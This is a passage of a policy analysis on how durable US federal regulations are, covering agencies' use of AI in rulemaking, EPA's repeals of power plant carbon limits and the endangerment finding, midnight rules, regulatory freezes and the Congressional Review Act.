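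Courts could slow the use of AI further. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency relying on a language model must explain how it chose, prompted and checked the model, just as courts have long required agencies to justify the mathematical models behind their rules. An official who approves an AI-written repeal after twelve minutes has arguably not considered the matter at all. But a challenger first has to know that the agency used AI. The legal scholar Bridget Dooling points out that agencies do not acknowledge AI use in specific rulemakings and that AI-written text can pass undetected (her paper is summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026).

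Checking is likely to remain slow for longer than drafting. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) suggests that agencies should use a model only where verifying its answer takes less effort than doing the work. A lawyer can easily check a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but checking that it is consistent with all of them is much harder. Entanglement creates a similar problem. Confirming that a provision does what the model says is easy, but confirming that nothing else in the code depends on it may mean reading much of the code. Agencies also have fewer people to do this checking. Experts quoted by Newhouse (2025) said that many public employees with the necessary technical skills had lost their jobs or left.

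AI tools probably weaken the protection that a rule gets from length and specialised vocabulary, and have so far done less to weaken the protection it gets from entanglement with other provisions, but that could change. Kawai and colleagues note that parties have little control over what they delete partly because they may not know which provisions depend on which. AI is well suited to tracing cross-references through a large body of text, and the mistakes its tools made in mid-2025 are a poor guide to what a new administration will have in 2029. Ascher expects agencies to keep using language models after Trump leaves office, because the next government will also have a lot to do and fewer people to do it. The same tools would help that government write complicated rules.

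### Evidence from the repeal of statutes

Political scientists have studied repeal most closely in Congress. Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, summarises research with Nate Birkhead that classified every bill introduced over 60 years as a repeal, an amendment, a reauthorisation, a spending bill or a new law. Repeals were the least likely of the five to pass either chamber, even with controls for other features of the bill. One reason is that a repeal leaves little to bargain over, because everyone knows it will restore the previous law. Members drafting a new law can trade provisions until they have a majority.

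The strongest predictors of successful repeal were political. Majorities repealed more when they had few internal factions and had just won control after a long time in the minority. Controlling both Congress and the presidency helped only a little. Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly, which counts against the idea that cumbersome laws are more likely to be repealed. Repeal was most likely in a law's first ten years. The chance then dropped sharply as groups that benefited from the law organised to defend it.

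Congress has sometimes amended a law it could not repeal. Republicans campaigned for years against the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, but failed to repeal it after winning control of Congress and the White House in 2016. They reduced the penalty for not having insurance to zero and left the rest largely in place. Kawai and colleagues cite the law itself as a kludge because it filled gaps in an existing mixture of private and public insurance. But the law also gave benefits to millions of voters, so its survival doesn't show that complexity protected it.

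Ragusa reports no test of whether complicated statutes outlast simple ones, and Potter studied how agencies make rules but not what later governments did to them. Thrower studied executive orders and found that presidents revoked longer ones more often. None of the three measured whether complex agency rules last longer than simple ones, so the claim that complexity makes regulations harder to undo rests mainly on theory and individual cases.

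## Repealing a rule by writing another: environmental regulation

Environmental rules are a fairer test than executive orders of whether technical complexity makes regulation durable, because most of the important ones are final rules with large scientific records. Since 2017, each new administration has set out to undo its predecessor's rules. The longest dispute is over carbon dioxide from power plants, where federal policy has reversed after each of the last three changes of president.

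### The steps of a repeal

An ordinary repeal goes through the same notice-and-comment process as the rule it removes. The proposal identifies the text the agency would delete, usually with an estimate of costs and benefits. Companies, states, campaign groups and scientific bodies often attach their own studies to their comments, and the final text may be narrower than the proposal. Then opponents sue. Under the Clean Air Act, they have 60 days from publication to file, and challenges to national rules go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

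The Supreme Court set the basic standard for these lawsuits in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the case about the Carter-era rule that required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The Reagan administration dropped the rule in 1981 because carmakers planned to put automatic belts in almost every car, and owners could detach most of those belts and leave them off. The government argued that repealing a rule was like declining to write one, a choice that courts rarely question. The Court disagreed and applied the same test to the repeal as to a new rule. All nine justices found the repeal arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Five also thought it had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly. In 1984 the Department of Transportation issued a new version of the requirement.

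The requirement was simple to state, but the agency's task was made difficult by its history, which included about 60 rulemaking notices and years of evidence that airbags worked.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) made reversals somewhat easier. After years of tolerating isolated swear words on television, the Federal Communications Commission had decided that a single one could break its indecency rules. The Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to four. An agency that reverses itself must acknowledge the change, stay within the statute and give good reasons, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It owes a more detailed explanation when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the old ones, or when people have relied heavily on the old policy. In 2016 the Labor Department lost a case because it had given only a brief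 explanation for withdrawing an overtime exemption on which car dealerships had relied for decades.

The requirement that agencies explain findings that contradict their earlier ones is the best legal support for the claim that complexity makes rules durable. Davis Noll and Revesz (2019) say in *Regulation in Transition* that a repealing agency faces a significant hurdle when facts or a well-conducted cost-benefit analysis support the old rule. Suppose an agency found that a device removes 90% of a pollutant at an affordable price. If it later calls the device unaffordable, it has to explain what was wrong with its earlier estimate, and a rule with hundreds of such findings gives those challenging the repeal hundreds of places to look for a mistake. But the findings protect the rule only to the extent that the repeal contradicts them. An agency that accepts the earlier estimate and gives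 more weight to cost needs only ordinary good reasons.

Davis Noll and Revesz add two practical obstacles to repeal. Repeals take so much staff time that an agency can attempt only a limited number at once, and repealing a complex rule presumably takes more. Repeal also becomes harder to justify once companies have bought equipment to comply, because it gives up the rule's benefits without recovering what they spent. A technical rule often lacks this second protection when it is most vulnerable, because companies may need years to prepare and its deadlines are set late to allow for that.

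### A process longer than a presidential term

Revesz (2025), a law professor who ran OIRA for the last two years of the Biden administration, writes in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* that an agency needs about two years to propose a rule and at least one more to finalize it. The median D.C. Circuit decision comes about 14 months after the final rule is published. The total is about 50 months, and a presidential term is 48, so on this timetable an administration that began work on its first day would leave office before a court ruled.

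The next administration therefore often takes over the legal defence of a rule it opposes. The Biden administration finished its power plant rule in April 2024, early enough that the next Congress could not overturn it under the Congressional Review Act, and published it in May. At the median pace, a court would have ruled on it in July 2025, six months after Trump returned to office. To have an even chance of a ruling before the inauguration, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would have had to publish the rule by about November 2023.

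Complexity makes this timing problem worse. If an agency spends an extra year gathering evidence, the rule may be easier to defend on its merits but less likely to reach a court while the administration that wrote it is still in office. Davis Noll and Revesz's 2022 follow-up, *Presidential Transitions: The New Rules*, estimates that a one-term president now has about two years to finish major policies, and that those finished later are vulnerable to rapid reversal.

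Repeals are subject to the same timetable, but an administration can go faster if it puts less work into the proposal. EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the power plant rule and proposed repealing it three months later. The agency planned to finish by December 2025, according to its *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*, but took until September 2026. The final rule came 15 months after the proposal, compared with about 11 months for the Biden rule it repealed.

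Other explanations for the delay are at least as plausible as the rule's technical content. The White House budget office, which includes OIRA, held the draft for four months from May 2026. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, suggested that the administration wanted to avoid undermining its own argument in a case due for hearing on 5 October. EPA published the repeal before the hearing, so that explanation is uncertain too.

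### Pausing a lawsuit or conceding it

A new administration can ask the court for an abeyance, which puts a lawsuit over its predecessor's regulation on hold while the agency decides whether to change the rule. The pause prevents the court from upholding the rule in an opinion that would make repeal harder to defend. It does not usually suspend the rule itself, but if a court has already blocked the rule, the block stays in place for as long as the pause lasts.

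The first Trump administration asked courts to hold cases in abeyance after the parties had filed their briefs, and in one case after oral argument. Davis Noll and Revesz found that the Biden administration asked for abeyances after oral argument in many more cases. Both parties now use the technique routinely. It also suits a government that opposes a well-supported rule, because stronger evidence makes a court more likely to uphold the rule.

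The Biden administration also conceded in court that several Trump-era rules were legally defective. Where no outside party had joined the case to defend the rule, the judges struck it down, and the agency did not have to write a repeal. When an administration concedes in this way, a rule's technical record does little to protect it unless a company, state or campaign group is already in the lawsuit and willing to rely on that record.

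### Writing a rule so that part of it can survive

An agency can also protect a rule by making it severable, so that if a court strikes down one provision, the others stay in force. Judges generally ask whether the agency would have adopted the remaining provisions on their own and whether those provisions would still work. Revesz recommends that agencies answer both questions in advance by raising severability in the proposal so that the public can comment, explaining in the preamble how each part would function alone, and including a severability clause in the binding text. Biden's agencies did this far more often, and in more detail, than earlier administrations had.

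An EPA plan to reduce nitrogen oxide pollution covered 23 states, and its cost estimates assumed that all of them would take part. After courts suspended the plan in 12 states, the Supreme Court concluded in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) that EPA had not explained why the measures would still be cost-effective in the other 11. Opponents could attack the plan more easily because the states' parts of it depended on one another, although that might also have made it awkward for a later administration to edit.

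A rule whose provisions depend on one another is harder to repeal in part, but courts are more likely to strike it down as a whole. Severable provisions survive better in court, but the agency has to explain in detail how each one can stand alone, and a later government can use that explanation to remove only the parts it dislikes. Drafters therefore can't get the full benefit of both approaches, and Biden's agencies mostly chose severability.

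### How repeals have fared since 2017

The first Trump administration won 23% of the court rulings on its regulatory policies, according to a tally by Davis Noll, who was litigation director at New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity. Estimates of a normal administration's success rate are often around 70%. The administration lost mainly because agencies skipped required steps, gave poor justifications or ignored what a statute told them to do. Agencies also tried to suspend rules that were already final. Since the early 1980s, judges had generally rejected such suspensions when agencies made them without taking comments.

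The tally is good evidence that the rulemaking procedure protects rules. It is weaker evidence that complexity does, because it covers policies in general and doesn't separate technical rules from simple ones. Opponents also choose which policies to challenge. Losing in court may do an administration little harm. Davis Noll and Revesz argue that suspending a rule can be worthwhile despite the risk of defeat, since companies don't have to comply during the lawsuit.

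There is no comparable win rate yet for the second Trump administration, whose largest environmental repeals date only from 2026. The early signs are mixed. The administration lost the Massachusetts case over wind energy permits in December 2025. At oral argument in October 2026, D.C. Circuit judges sounded doubtful about EPA's extension of deadlines for cutting methane from oil and gas sites, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*, though oral arguments are an unreliable guide to rulings. EPA has kept finishing repeals. In February 2026 it repealed Biden's tighter limits on mercury from power plants, as described in its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026).

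### Power plant carbon limits, 2015 to 2026

EPA wrote the power plant rules under Section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which tells it to identify the best system of emission reduction that is "adequately demonstrated", taking account of cost, energy needs and other effects, and then to set limits based on that system, as Harvard's environmental and energy law programme explains (Harvard EELP, 2024). Deciding what counts as adequately demonstrated requires evidence about boilers, turbines, pipelines and underground storage, so these are among the most technical rules the government writes.

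| Administration | Rule | Main method | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Clean Power Plan, 2015 | Shifting generation from coal to gas and renewables | Supreme Court blocked it in 2016; it never took effect |
| Trump | Affordable Clean Energy rule, 2019 | Efficiency improvements at coal plants | D.C. Circuit struck it down in January 2021 |
| Biden | Carbon Pollution Standards, 2024 | Carbon capture, or burning some gas at coal plants | EPA repealed most of it in September 2026 |

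The Clean Power Plan aimed to cut the power sector's emissions by 32% from 2005 levels by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016 while lawsuits continued. The D.C. Circuit heard the case that September but had not ruled when Trump took office in 2017, and it paused the case that year at the new administration's request. The plan stayed blocked until EPA repealed it in 2019. EPA based the repeal on the legal argument that Section 111 did not let it require utilities to shift from one kind of plant to another, so it had little need to dispute the plan's engineering or economics.

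The D.C. Circuit rejected this reading of the law and struck down the replacement rule on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's term. But in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court sided with the plan's opponents. Under what is known as the major questions doctrine, it held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before claiming an unheralded power that would transform its authority. The Clean Power Plan had been out of force for years by then, but the ruling stopped the Biden administration from bringing it back in the same form.

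Chemnick (2026) reports in *EPA’s power plant repeal could leave some rules in place* that the power sector has come close to the plan's 32% cut years ahead of the target date. Much of that cut came from cheaper gas and renewables, so it shouldn't be counted as a sign of durable regulation.

After *West Virginia*, Biden's EPA relied mainly on measures that a plant could take itself. Its 2024 rule would have made coal plants eliminate nearly all their carbon emissions by 2039 or shut down (Plumer, 2026, *States Sue Over Trump’s Repeal of Climate Rules for Power Plants*). New gas plants that ran at least 40% of the time would have had to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide from 2032. Nearly two dozen Republican-led states and several utilities sued. The courts declined to suspend the rule, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case in December 2024, but the new administration had the case paused in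 February 2025, before the judges had ruled. Because the main deadlines were at least seven years away, few companies had spent money that would have given them a reason to defend the rule.

In June 2025, EPA (2025) proposed two versions of the repeal. The main version would have ended all carbon standards for power plants, on the grounds that these plants do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution. The alternative would have repealed only the most demanding requirements, chiefly those based on carbon capture, on the grounds that the technology was not ready. This was the more cautious choice, since it would not stop a later government from regulating the plants again. Most of the utility groups that commented asked EPA to base its decision on the state of the technology.

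That choice committed EPA to a technical argument, and opponents attacked it with the 2024 record. CATF and NRDC (2025), two environmental groups, pointed out that the proposal disputed the earlier findings about capturing carbon dioxide but not those about transporting and storing it. A comment filed by a group of states through the California Attorney General argued that EPA had to set some standard and consider alternatives to full repeal, which resembles the argument about airbags in *State Farm*. EPA had also done no new modelling for the proposal, which some lawyers considered a weak point.

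The same legal test can work against the agency that wrote a rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, noted that EPA had previously concluded that carbon capture was not the best system for existing plants, and argued that the Biden administration had not given an adequate reason for changing its mind in 2024. Both sides can therefore use a long record of earlier decisions, and in this case EPA supported the industry's reading of it.

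EPA finalised the narrower repeal on 14 September 2026. Its accompanying fact sheet said that the required technology was not available at the necessary scale and pace (EPA, 2026). According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump EPA Proposes Repeal of Power Plant Endangerment Finding* (2026), EPA also considered some of the 2024 methods unlawful under *West Virginia*. On the same day, EPA proposed to abolish the remaining carbon standards, saying that Congress had never given it authority to regulate power plants in response to global climate change.

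Several standards therefore survive for now. New gas plants still have to meet efficiency requirements, or burn cleaner fuels if they run only at times of high demand. A 2015 standard that requires new coal plants to capture 40% of their carbon dioxide is also in force. It outlasted Trump's first term largely because nobody was planning to build such a plant, so there was little to gain by removing it. EPA estimates that its September repeal will save $310 billion, and that ending the remaining standards would save $370 million in compliance costs over 20 years. The remaining provisions are no less technical than the repealed ones, and although the two estimates measure different things, the gap between them suggests that EPA removed the expensive provisions first.

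Health and environmental groups sued within days (Gopal 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA's Latest Attempt*). On 1 October, 21 states led by New York also sued, arguing that EPA had ignored reasonable alternatives and the health costs of more pollution (Daly and McDermott 2026, *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions*). The repeal was due to take effect on 16 November 2026, and no court had ruled on its merits by early that month (Jones 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*). A decision at the median pace would come around November 2027, leaving just over a year of Trump's term for any Supreme Court review.

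### The endangerment finding

In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In 2009 EPA issued its scientific case for regulating them, separately from any emission limits. This document, known as the endangerment finding, concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that emissions from new vehicles contribute to the danger. EPA needed the finding before it could set carbon standards for vehicles, and much of the government's other climate regulation relied on it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012, and it remained in place through Trump's first term.

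The finding lasted more than sixteen years, which makes it one of the better examples of a large scientific record discouraging repeal. When EPA proposed to rescind it in July 2025, the agency tried to challenge the science directly, relying heavily on a report by five climate contrarians whom the energy secretary had picked. Critics filed many objections in the public docket, and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the government, concluded in a 135-page assessment that the evidence of harm had become stronger since 2009. A federal court also found that the group had violated transparency laws, and the Energy Department disbanded it.

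EPA rescinded the finding in February 2026 anyway, but it dropped the scientific argument. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, report that EPA said in a footnote that it would not rely on the group's report because of concerns raised by commenters. It described the repeal as a matter of statutory interpretation and therefore outside the National Academies' field. The new case rested on three readings of the Clean Air Act: that "air pollution" covers only pollution with local or regional effects, that EPA must consider endangerment together with the standards that would follow, including their cost, and that EPA can't separate the danger of climate change as a whole from how much a particular sector contributes to it. EPA applied the logic of severability to the repeal, declaring each reading sufficient on its own so that the repeal would survive if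 courts rejected one or two of them.

EPA's economic analysis would have been a serious weakness if the repeal had depended on it. While Trump announced savings of more than $1.3 trillion, higher fuel, repair and other costs came to almost $1.5 trillion in EPA's main scenario, before counting any damage to the climate or public health. But an agency that says the law forbids a rule can argue that the balance of costs and benefits is irrelevant.

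EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) kept one factual argument as a separate reason for repeal, that the vehicle rules were futile because they could not materially affect global climate change. Opponents of the repeal have concentrated on this point. In July 2026 a coalition of states, cities and environmental groups asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the case for 30 days, saying EPA had replaced its original futility analysis with a new one whose data and methods the public had never seen. Menton, who supports the repeal, called the motion a delaying tactic in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Delay could help the challengers, because a Democratic president who took office in 2029 could stop defending the repeal. By mid-August, six months after the first lawsuit, the court had not set a schedule for briefs on the merits, according to *D.C.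 Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a blog that also opposes climate regulation.

### Calling the old rule unlawful

The administration has tried two ways of using legal arguments to make repeal easier, and the more radical one skips the comment period. On 9 April 2025 Trump ordered agencies, in a memorandum titled "Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations", to compare their rules with ten Supreme Court decisions, including *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Where a rule was clearly unlawful, they were to repeal it without notice and comment if they could. The legal basis was the "good cause" exception in the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets an agency skip comments when they are unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, on the grounds that the public has no interest in keeping an unlawful rule.

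This argument's weakness is that a rule's legality is usually in dispute, and courts have traditionally interpreted the exception narrowly. EPA published proposals and took comments for both of its largest climate repeals, which covered the endangerment finding and the power plant rule. The administration's clearest repeal without comments was on showerheads, and nobody sued over it. A technical rule with well-funded defenders may therefore still get a comment period, though probably because of its defenders rather than its technical complexity.

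The second approach keeps the comment period but bases the repeal on the meaning of the statute. *Loper Bright* has made this approach more attractive. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. *Loper Bright* ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. Trump's agencies use the decision to argue that their predecessors relied on that deference to stretch their powers. When EPA (2026) announced the power plant repeal, it said it was following the "best reading" of the Clean Air Act, the standard judges apply under *Loper Bright*.

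Under the decision, an agency that denies its own authority gets no more deference than one that claims it, so EPA must persuade judges that its reading is right, not merely reasonable. Its opponents can cite *Massachusetts*, a Supreme Court precedent. If they win on the legal points, EPA can't switch to a scientific defence that it abandoned before the final rule, because courts judge an agency's action on the reasons it gave at the time. EPA would have to rely on the futility argument or start again.

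But a victory for EPA would last much longer than an ordinary repeal. A later government can gather new evidence and try again if a court decides that carbon capture was not ready in 2024. But if the Supreme Court decides that the Clean Air Act does not cover global pollution, no future EPA could regulate it under that law, whatever the evidence, unless Congress changed the law or the Court overruled its decision. Before *Loper Bright*, an agency had more freedom to return to an earlier interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

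The legal route also has a political drawback. In the case the Supreme Court took up in October 2026, Boulder, Colorado, is seeking damages from oil companies for climate change. The administration supports the companies, arguing in part that the Clean Air Act makes EPA the main regulator of greenhouse gases and leaves no room for state lawsuits. That is hard to reconcile with EPA's claim that the Act gives it no such role. Michael Gerrard of Columbia University told Chemnick that the administration could still argue that the Constitution reserves the issue for the federal government, but that its position was weaker. Some companies may come to prefer a mild federal rule to many state lawsuits.

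A large technical record probably made it harder for EPA to attack the science of the endangerment finding, but it did not save the finding. EPA switched to an argument that could not be rebutted with that record and that would bind future governments if it succeeded. Biden's agencies seem to have anticipated some of this. Revesz describes how they increasingly listed earlier rules that had used the same powers, to show that a new rule was not claiming an "unheralded" authority. Such lists help defend a rule against repeal on legal grounds, but they are legal history and could support a rule with very little technical content.

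New kinds of regulation have less of that history to draw on. If the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule for AI developers, a new administration could have argued that the Defense Production Act, which predates AI models, did not authorise the rule.

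## Rules issued late in a term and the Congressional Review Act

EPA took more than a year to repeal most of the power plant rule. A new government can remove its predecessor's newest rules much faster, in some cases within hours of the inauguration, without having to study their contents. These faster methods matter because agencies finish many rules near the end of a presidency.

### Counting midnight rules

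Researchers usually define a midnight rule as one that an agency finishes between Election Day and Inauguration Day when the presidency is changing parties. Febrizio (2022), in *Quantifying the Effects of Humane Society v. Department of Agriculture*, counted 864 such rules at the end of Obama's presidency and 739 at the end of Trump's first term. Only 40 of Obama's and 48 of Trump's were economically significant, which generally means an effect on the economy of at least $100 million a year.

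O'Connell (2007) found in *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* that agencies generally completed more rules in the last quarter of each administration, based on agencies' own reports of their rulemaking between 1983 and 2003. Changes in Congress can have a similar effect. Cabinet departments as a group finished more actions after the 1994 election, when Clinton's party lost both chambers, than in Clinton's last quarter in office. Presidents usually started fewer rules in their first year than in later ones, which probably adds to the rush at the end.

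The Mercatus Center's *Midnight Regulations FAQ* reports that regulatory output rises late in a term even when the president wins re-election, though less than when the administration changes. The center, which generally favours less regulation, also reports that agencies' analysis gets worse during the rush and that OIRA's oversight weakens. It measures rules by counting binding words such as "shall" and "must" rather than pages, because a rule's length is a poor guide to how many requirements it contains.

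*In the Midnight Hour*, by Balla, Carrigan and colleagues, cites several studies that found weaker cost-benefit analysis in midnight rules, and cites the law professor Jack Beermann for the wider view that such rules are deficient in both process and outcome. The paper then tests whether agencies also cut back on public participation, using 962 rules that OIRA reviewed around the four changes of party in the White House between 2000 and 2021. Comment periods averaged 85 days for midnight rules and 79 for the others, which was not a statistically significant difference, and agencies extended the comment period more often for midnight rules (25% against 16%).

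Agencies consulted most thoroughly on midnight rules they had proposed before the last two years of the term. Comment periods for these rules averaged 139 days, compared with 78 for all other rules, and agencies extended 43% of them. Balla and colleagues suggest that such rules take years because they are controversial, complex or otherwise difficult. One example is EPA's rule restricting the use of scientific studies whose underlying data are not public. EPA proposed it early in Trump's first term, extended the comment period, held a hearing, published a revised proposal, and finished the rule only as the term was ending. A federal court later struck it down.

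Only about 5% of the sample fits this description, and the study did not measure complexity directly. But it suggests a drawback of complexity that the usual claim omits. A rule that takes longer to write is more likely to be among the last an administration finishes, and those are the easiest for its successor to remove.

### The regulatory freeze

The Office of the Federal Register posts final rules for public inspection shortly before publishing them, and new administrations have used this gap to withdraw rules. Febrizio looked at everything posted for inspection between 15 and 31 January in 2017 and 2021. The Trump administration withdrew 14 of 157 final rules in 2017, or about 9%, and the Biden administration withdrew 3 of 86 in 2021, or about 3.5%. Biden's three were all significant rules. Trump's 14 included important rules, routine ones and one from BIS, the agency that later wrote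 the AI Diffusion Rule.

An official may have only a few hours on Inauguration Day to send the withdrawal letter, which is too little time to assess a technical rule. The incoming team must therefore either decide beforehand which rules to withdraw or withdraw every rule it can. The 2017 list looks more like the second approach.

In July 2022 the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Humane Society v. Department of Agriculture* that an agency must go through notice and comment to withdraw a final rule that is already on public inspection. The decision affects few rules, but it gives an outgoing administration a little more time to issue rules that its successor cannot withdraw without that process.

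Withdrawals are one part of the regulatory freeze that new presidents order on taking office. An early example is the memorandum that Andrew Card, George W. Bush's chief of staff, sent to agencies within hours of the 2001 inauguration. He told them to send nothing to the Federal Register without a Bush appointee's approval, to withdraw rules that the Register had not yet published, and to delay the effective dates of published rules that had not yet taken effect. As transportation secretary in the last months of George H. W. Bush's presidency, Card had himself proposed looser limits on truck drivers' hours, which the Clinton administration scrapped two weeks after taking office.

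New administrations now routinely delay the effective dates of late-term rules by 60 days, according to Revesz. The Administrative Procedure Act allows this without public comment only if the rule has not yet taken effect. During the delay, the new administration can look for a way to extend it, sometimes through a quick rulemaking, and companies have little reason to start spending on compliance.

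A rule's effective date therefore matters especially in January. Major rules, which generally have an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, cannot take effect until 60 days after publication, and most others must wait 30 days. To have a major rule in force by 20 January, an agency has to publish it within about two weeks of the election. EPA published its rule on methane emissions charges for oil and gas sites on 18 November 2024, and it took effect on 17 January 2025, the Biden administration's last working day. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on the day of publication, which is allowed only in special circumstances.

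The longer wait depends on a rule's economic effect, not its technical content. But rules with large economic effects are often technical, so many of the rules that advocates expect to last longest are also the easiest to postpone.

### How Congress cancels a rule

Congress can still use the Congressional Review Act against a rule that took effect before the inauguration and so escaped the freeze. The Act's procedure starts when an agency submits the rule to both chambers, but the Senate parliamentarian starts the clock only on the date the Congressional Record gives for the rule's referral to a Senate committee. Recesses can delay that date by weeks. In 2024 the Senate planned to be away for five weeks from 5 August and for another six from 30 September.

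Members then have 60 legislative days to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. Only days in session count, so the period can last many months. If Congress adjourns for the year before the period ends, the period restarts in the next session. A new Congress can therefore cancel rules that agencies submitted during the lookback period, the last 60 legislative days of the previous Congress.

Nobody can know in advance when the lookback period will begin because officials count backwards from the day Congress adjourns, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *After Midnight* explains. In late August 2024, the Congressional Research Service estimated that the period had begun on 1 August, but Congress then met for more days than expected, which moved the start to 16 August.

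In the Senate, opponents can normally block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to move ahead. A disapproval resolution needs only a simple majority, as long as the Senate votes within its own 60-day window. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Presidents rarely want to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the Act works mainly just after the White House changes party, when the new president's party also controls Congress. That combination is common. The last president to take office facing a Congress controlled by the other party was George H. W. Bush in 1989.

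Once a resolution becomes law, the rule is treated as if it had never taken effect. The agency also cannot issue a "substantially the same" rule unless Congress specifically authorises it. Courts have not settled how much this forbids, though one appeals court recently read the restriction narrowly. The Act also bars courts from reviewing what Congress does under it, according to Harvard EELP's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*.

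Congress can cancel a rule under this procedure without considering its technical content. A senator can vote to cancel an efficiency standard for refrigerators without knowing how the Energy Department calculated it. The Act fixes the wording of the resolution, which names the agency and the rule and states Congress's disapproval. Members do not have to give reasons, answer comments or estimate what the cancellation will cost. The arbitrary-and-capricious test, which defeated the Reagan administration's repeal of the seatbelt rule, applies to agencies but not to Congress.

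Entanglement is the one kind of complexity that might still matter. A resolution cannot amend a rule, so a majority that likes half of it must cancel all of it or leave it in place. The ban on similar rules is another reason to hesitate, since a government that wants its own version might be barring its agency from writing one. On the other hand, cancelling a rule restores the text it replaced, so Congress doesn't have to work out how to fill the gap, as an agency must when it deletes an entangled provision. Both effects are plausible, and the published analyses of the Act's use don't show which is stronger.

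### From one cancelled rule to 42

Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel one rule in the Act's first 20 years, then began using it regularly when the presidency changed party. The figures below come from Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*, current to 11 December 2025.

| President | Resolutions signed | Resolutions vetoed |
|---|---|---|
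| George W. Bush | 1 | 0 |
| Barack Obama | 0 | 5 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 16 | 1 |
| Joe Biden | 3 | 11 |
| Donald Trump, second term (to 11 December 2025) | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 17 |

In 2001, Bush and Congress cancelled a Clinton-era standard meant to protect workers from injuries such as those caused by repetitive movement. The rule and its long preamble filled about 600 pages of the Federal Register. The Clinton administration had also finished energy standards for washing machines in its last months, and O'Connell notes that the Bush administration kept them. Both rules were technical and issued late, so neither property explains why only one survived.

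In 2017 Republicans used the Act against 14 rules issued late in the Obama administration. They also used it against two actions of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of which dated from 2013 and had never been submitted to Congress. GAO, Congress's auditor, decided in 2017 that this action was a rule, so Congress could disapprove it four years or more after the Bureau had taken it.

Congress used this method much more widely in 2025. *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, a Regulatory Review essay co-written by Revesz, sorts the year's 22 resolutions into two groups. Thirteen followed the ordinary route and concerned rules that agencies had submitted during the lookback period. The other nine concerned actions that the Biden administration had not regarded as rules.

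Three of the nine were waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal government's. Biden's EPA had granted one in 2023 and two just before he left office. Trump's EPA submitted all three to Congress, and Republicans cancelled them even though GAO and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that waivers were not rules. The other six were land management plans from the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management, the oldest from April 2022. Republicans asked GAO for its opinion on these, GAO said they were rules, and the Senate's review period started on the day of GAO's decision.

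The essay criticizes this method, and Revesz had a stake in the rules that Congress cancelled, but the practical point is hard to dispute. If an agency never submitted an action because it did not consider it a rule, Congress may be able to cancel it years later, perhaps even if it dates from 1996, when the Act became law. This could matter for AI, since agencies have made much of their AI policy through guidance and memos, which they may not think to submit. An agency can easily withdraw guidance itself, but if Congress cancels it under the Act, a later administration may not be able to bring it back.

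Congress was still using the Act in 2026. On 2 December the Senate's floor schedule listed a resolution against an EPA decision on California's pollution standards for ships at berth, according to Newsroom America, which relays notices from the Library of Congress. The total by December 2026 was therefore at least 42. Senators also used the Act that year to try to preserve regulations, introducing a group of resolutions in May to stop the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from withdrawing its own consumer protections. Because a withdrawal is itself a rule, cancelling it restores the original.

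### Which rules Congress chose

Eighteen of the 22 actions that Congress cancelled in 2025 concerned the environment. Six came from EPA, six from the Bureau of Land Management, four from the Energy Department, and one each from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and the National Park Service. The other four dealt with overdraft fees, digital payment apps, bank mergers and tax reporting on digital assets. The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* gives the full list, which includes actions on oil leasing in Alaska and on motor vehicles in a single national recreation area.

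Congress could have disapproved more than 1,000 rules, about 100 of them significant, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *Biden Administration Rulemakings at Risk for Congressional Review Act Cancellation* (2025). It cancelled 13 by the ordinary route, or roughly 1%. By this measure, most late rules survive, whether simple or complex. Each resolution takes up time on the Senate floor, and most late rules are too routine to justify it.

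The Regulatory Review reports that OIRA reviewed more than 100 major rules that agencies issued during the lookback period without a court-approved deadline. Congress cancelled only two of them, both from EPA. One was the methane charge, which had taken effect three days before the inauguration. The other restricted large polluters' ability to escape strict limits on toxic air pollution by reclassifying themselves as smaller sources.

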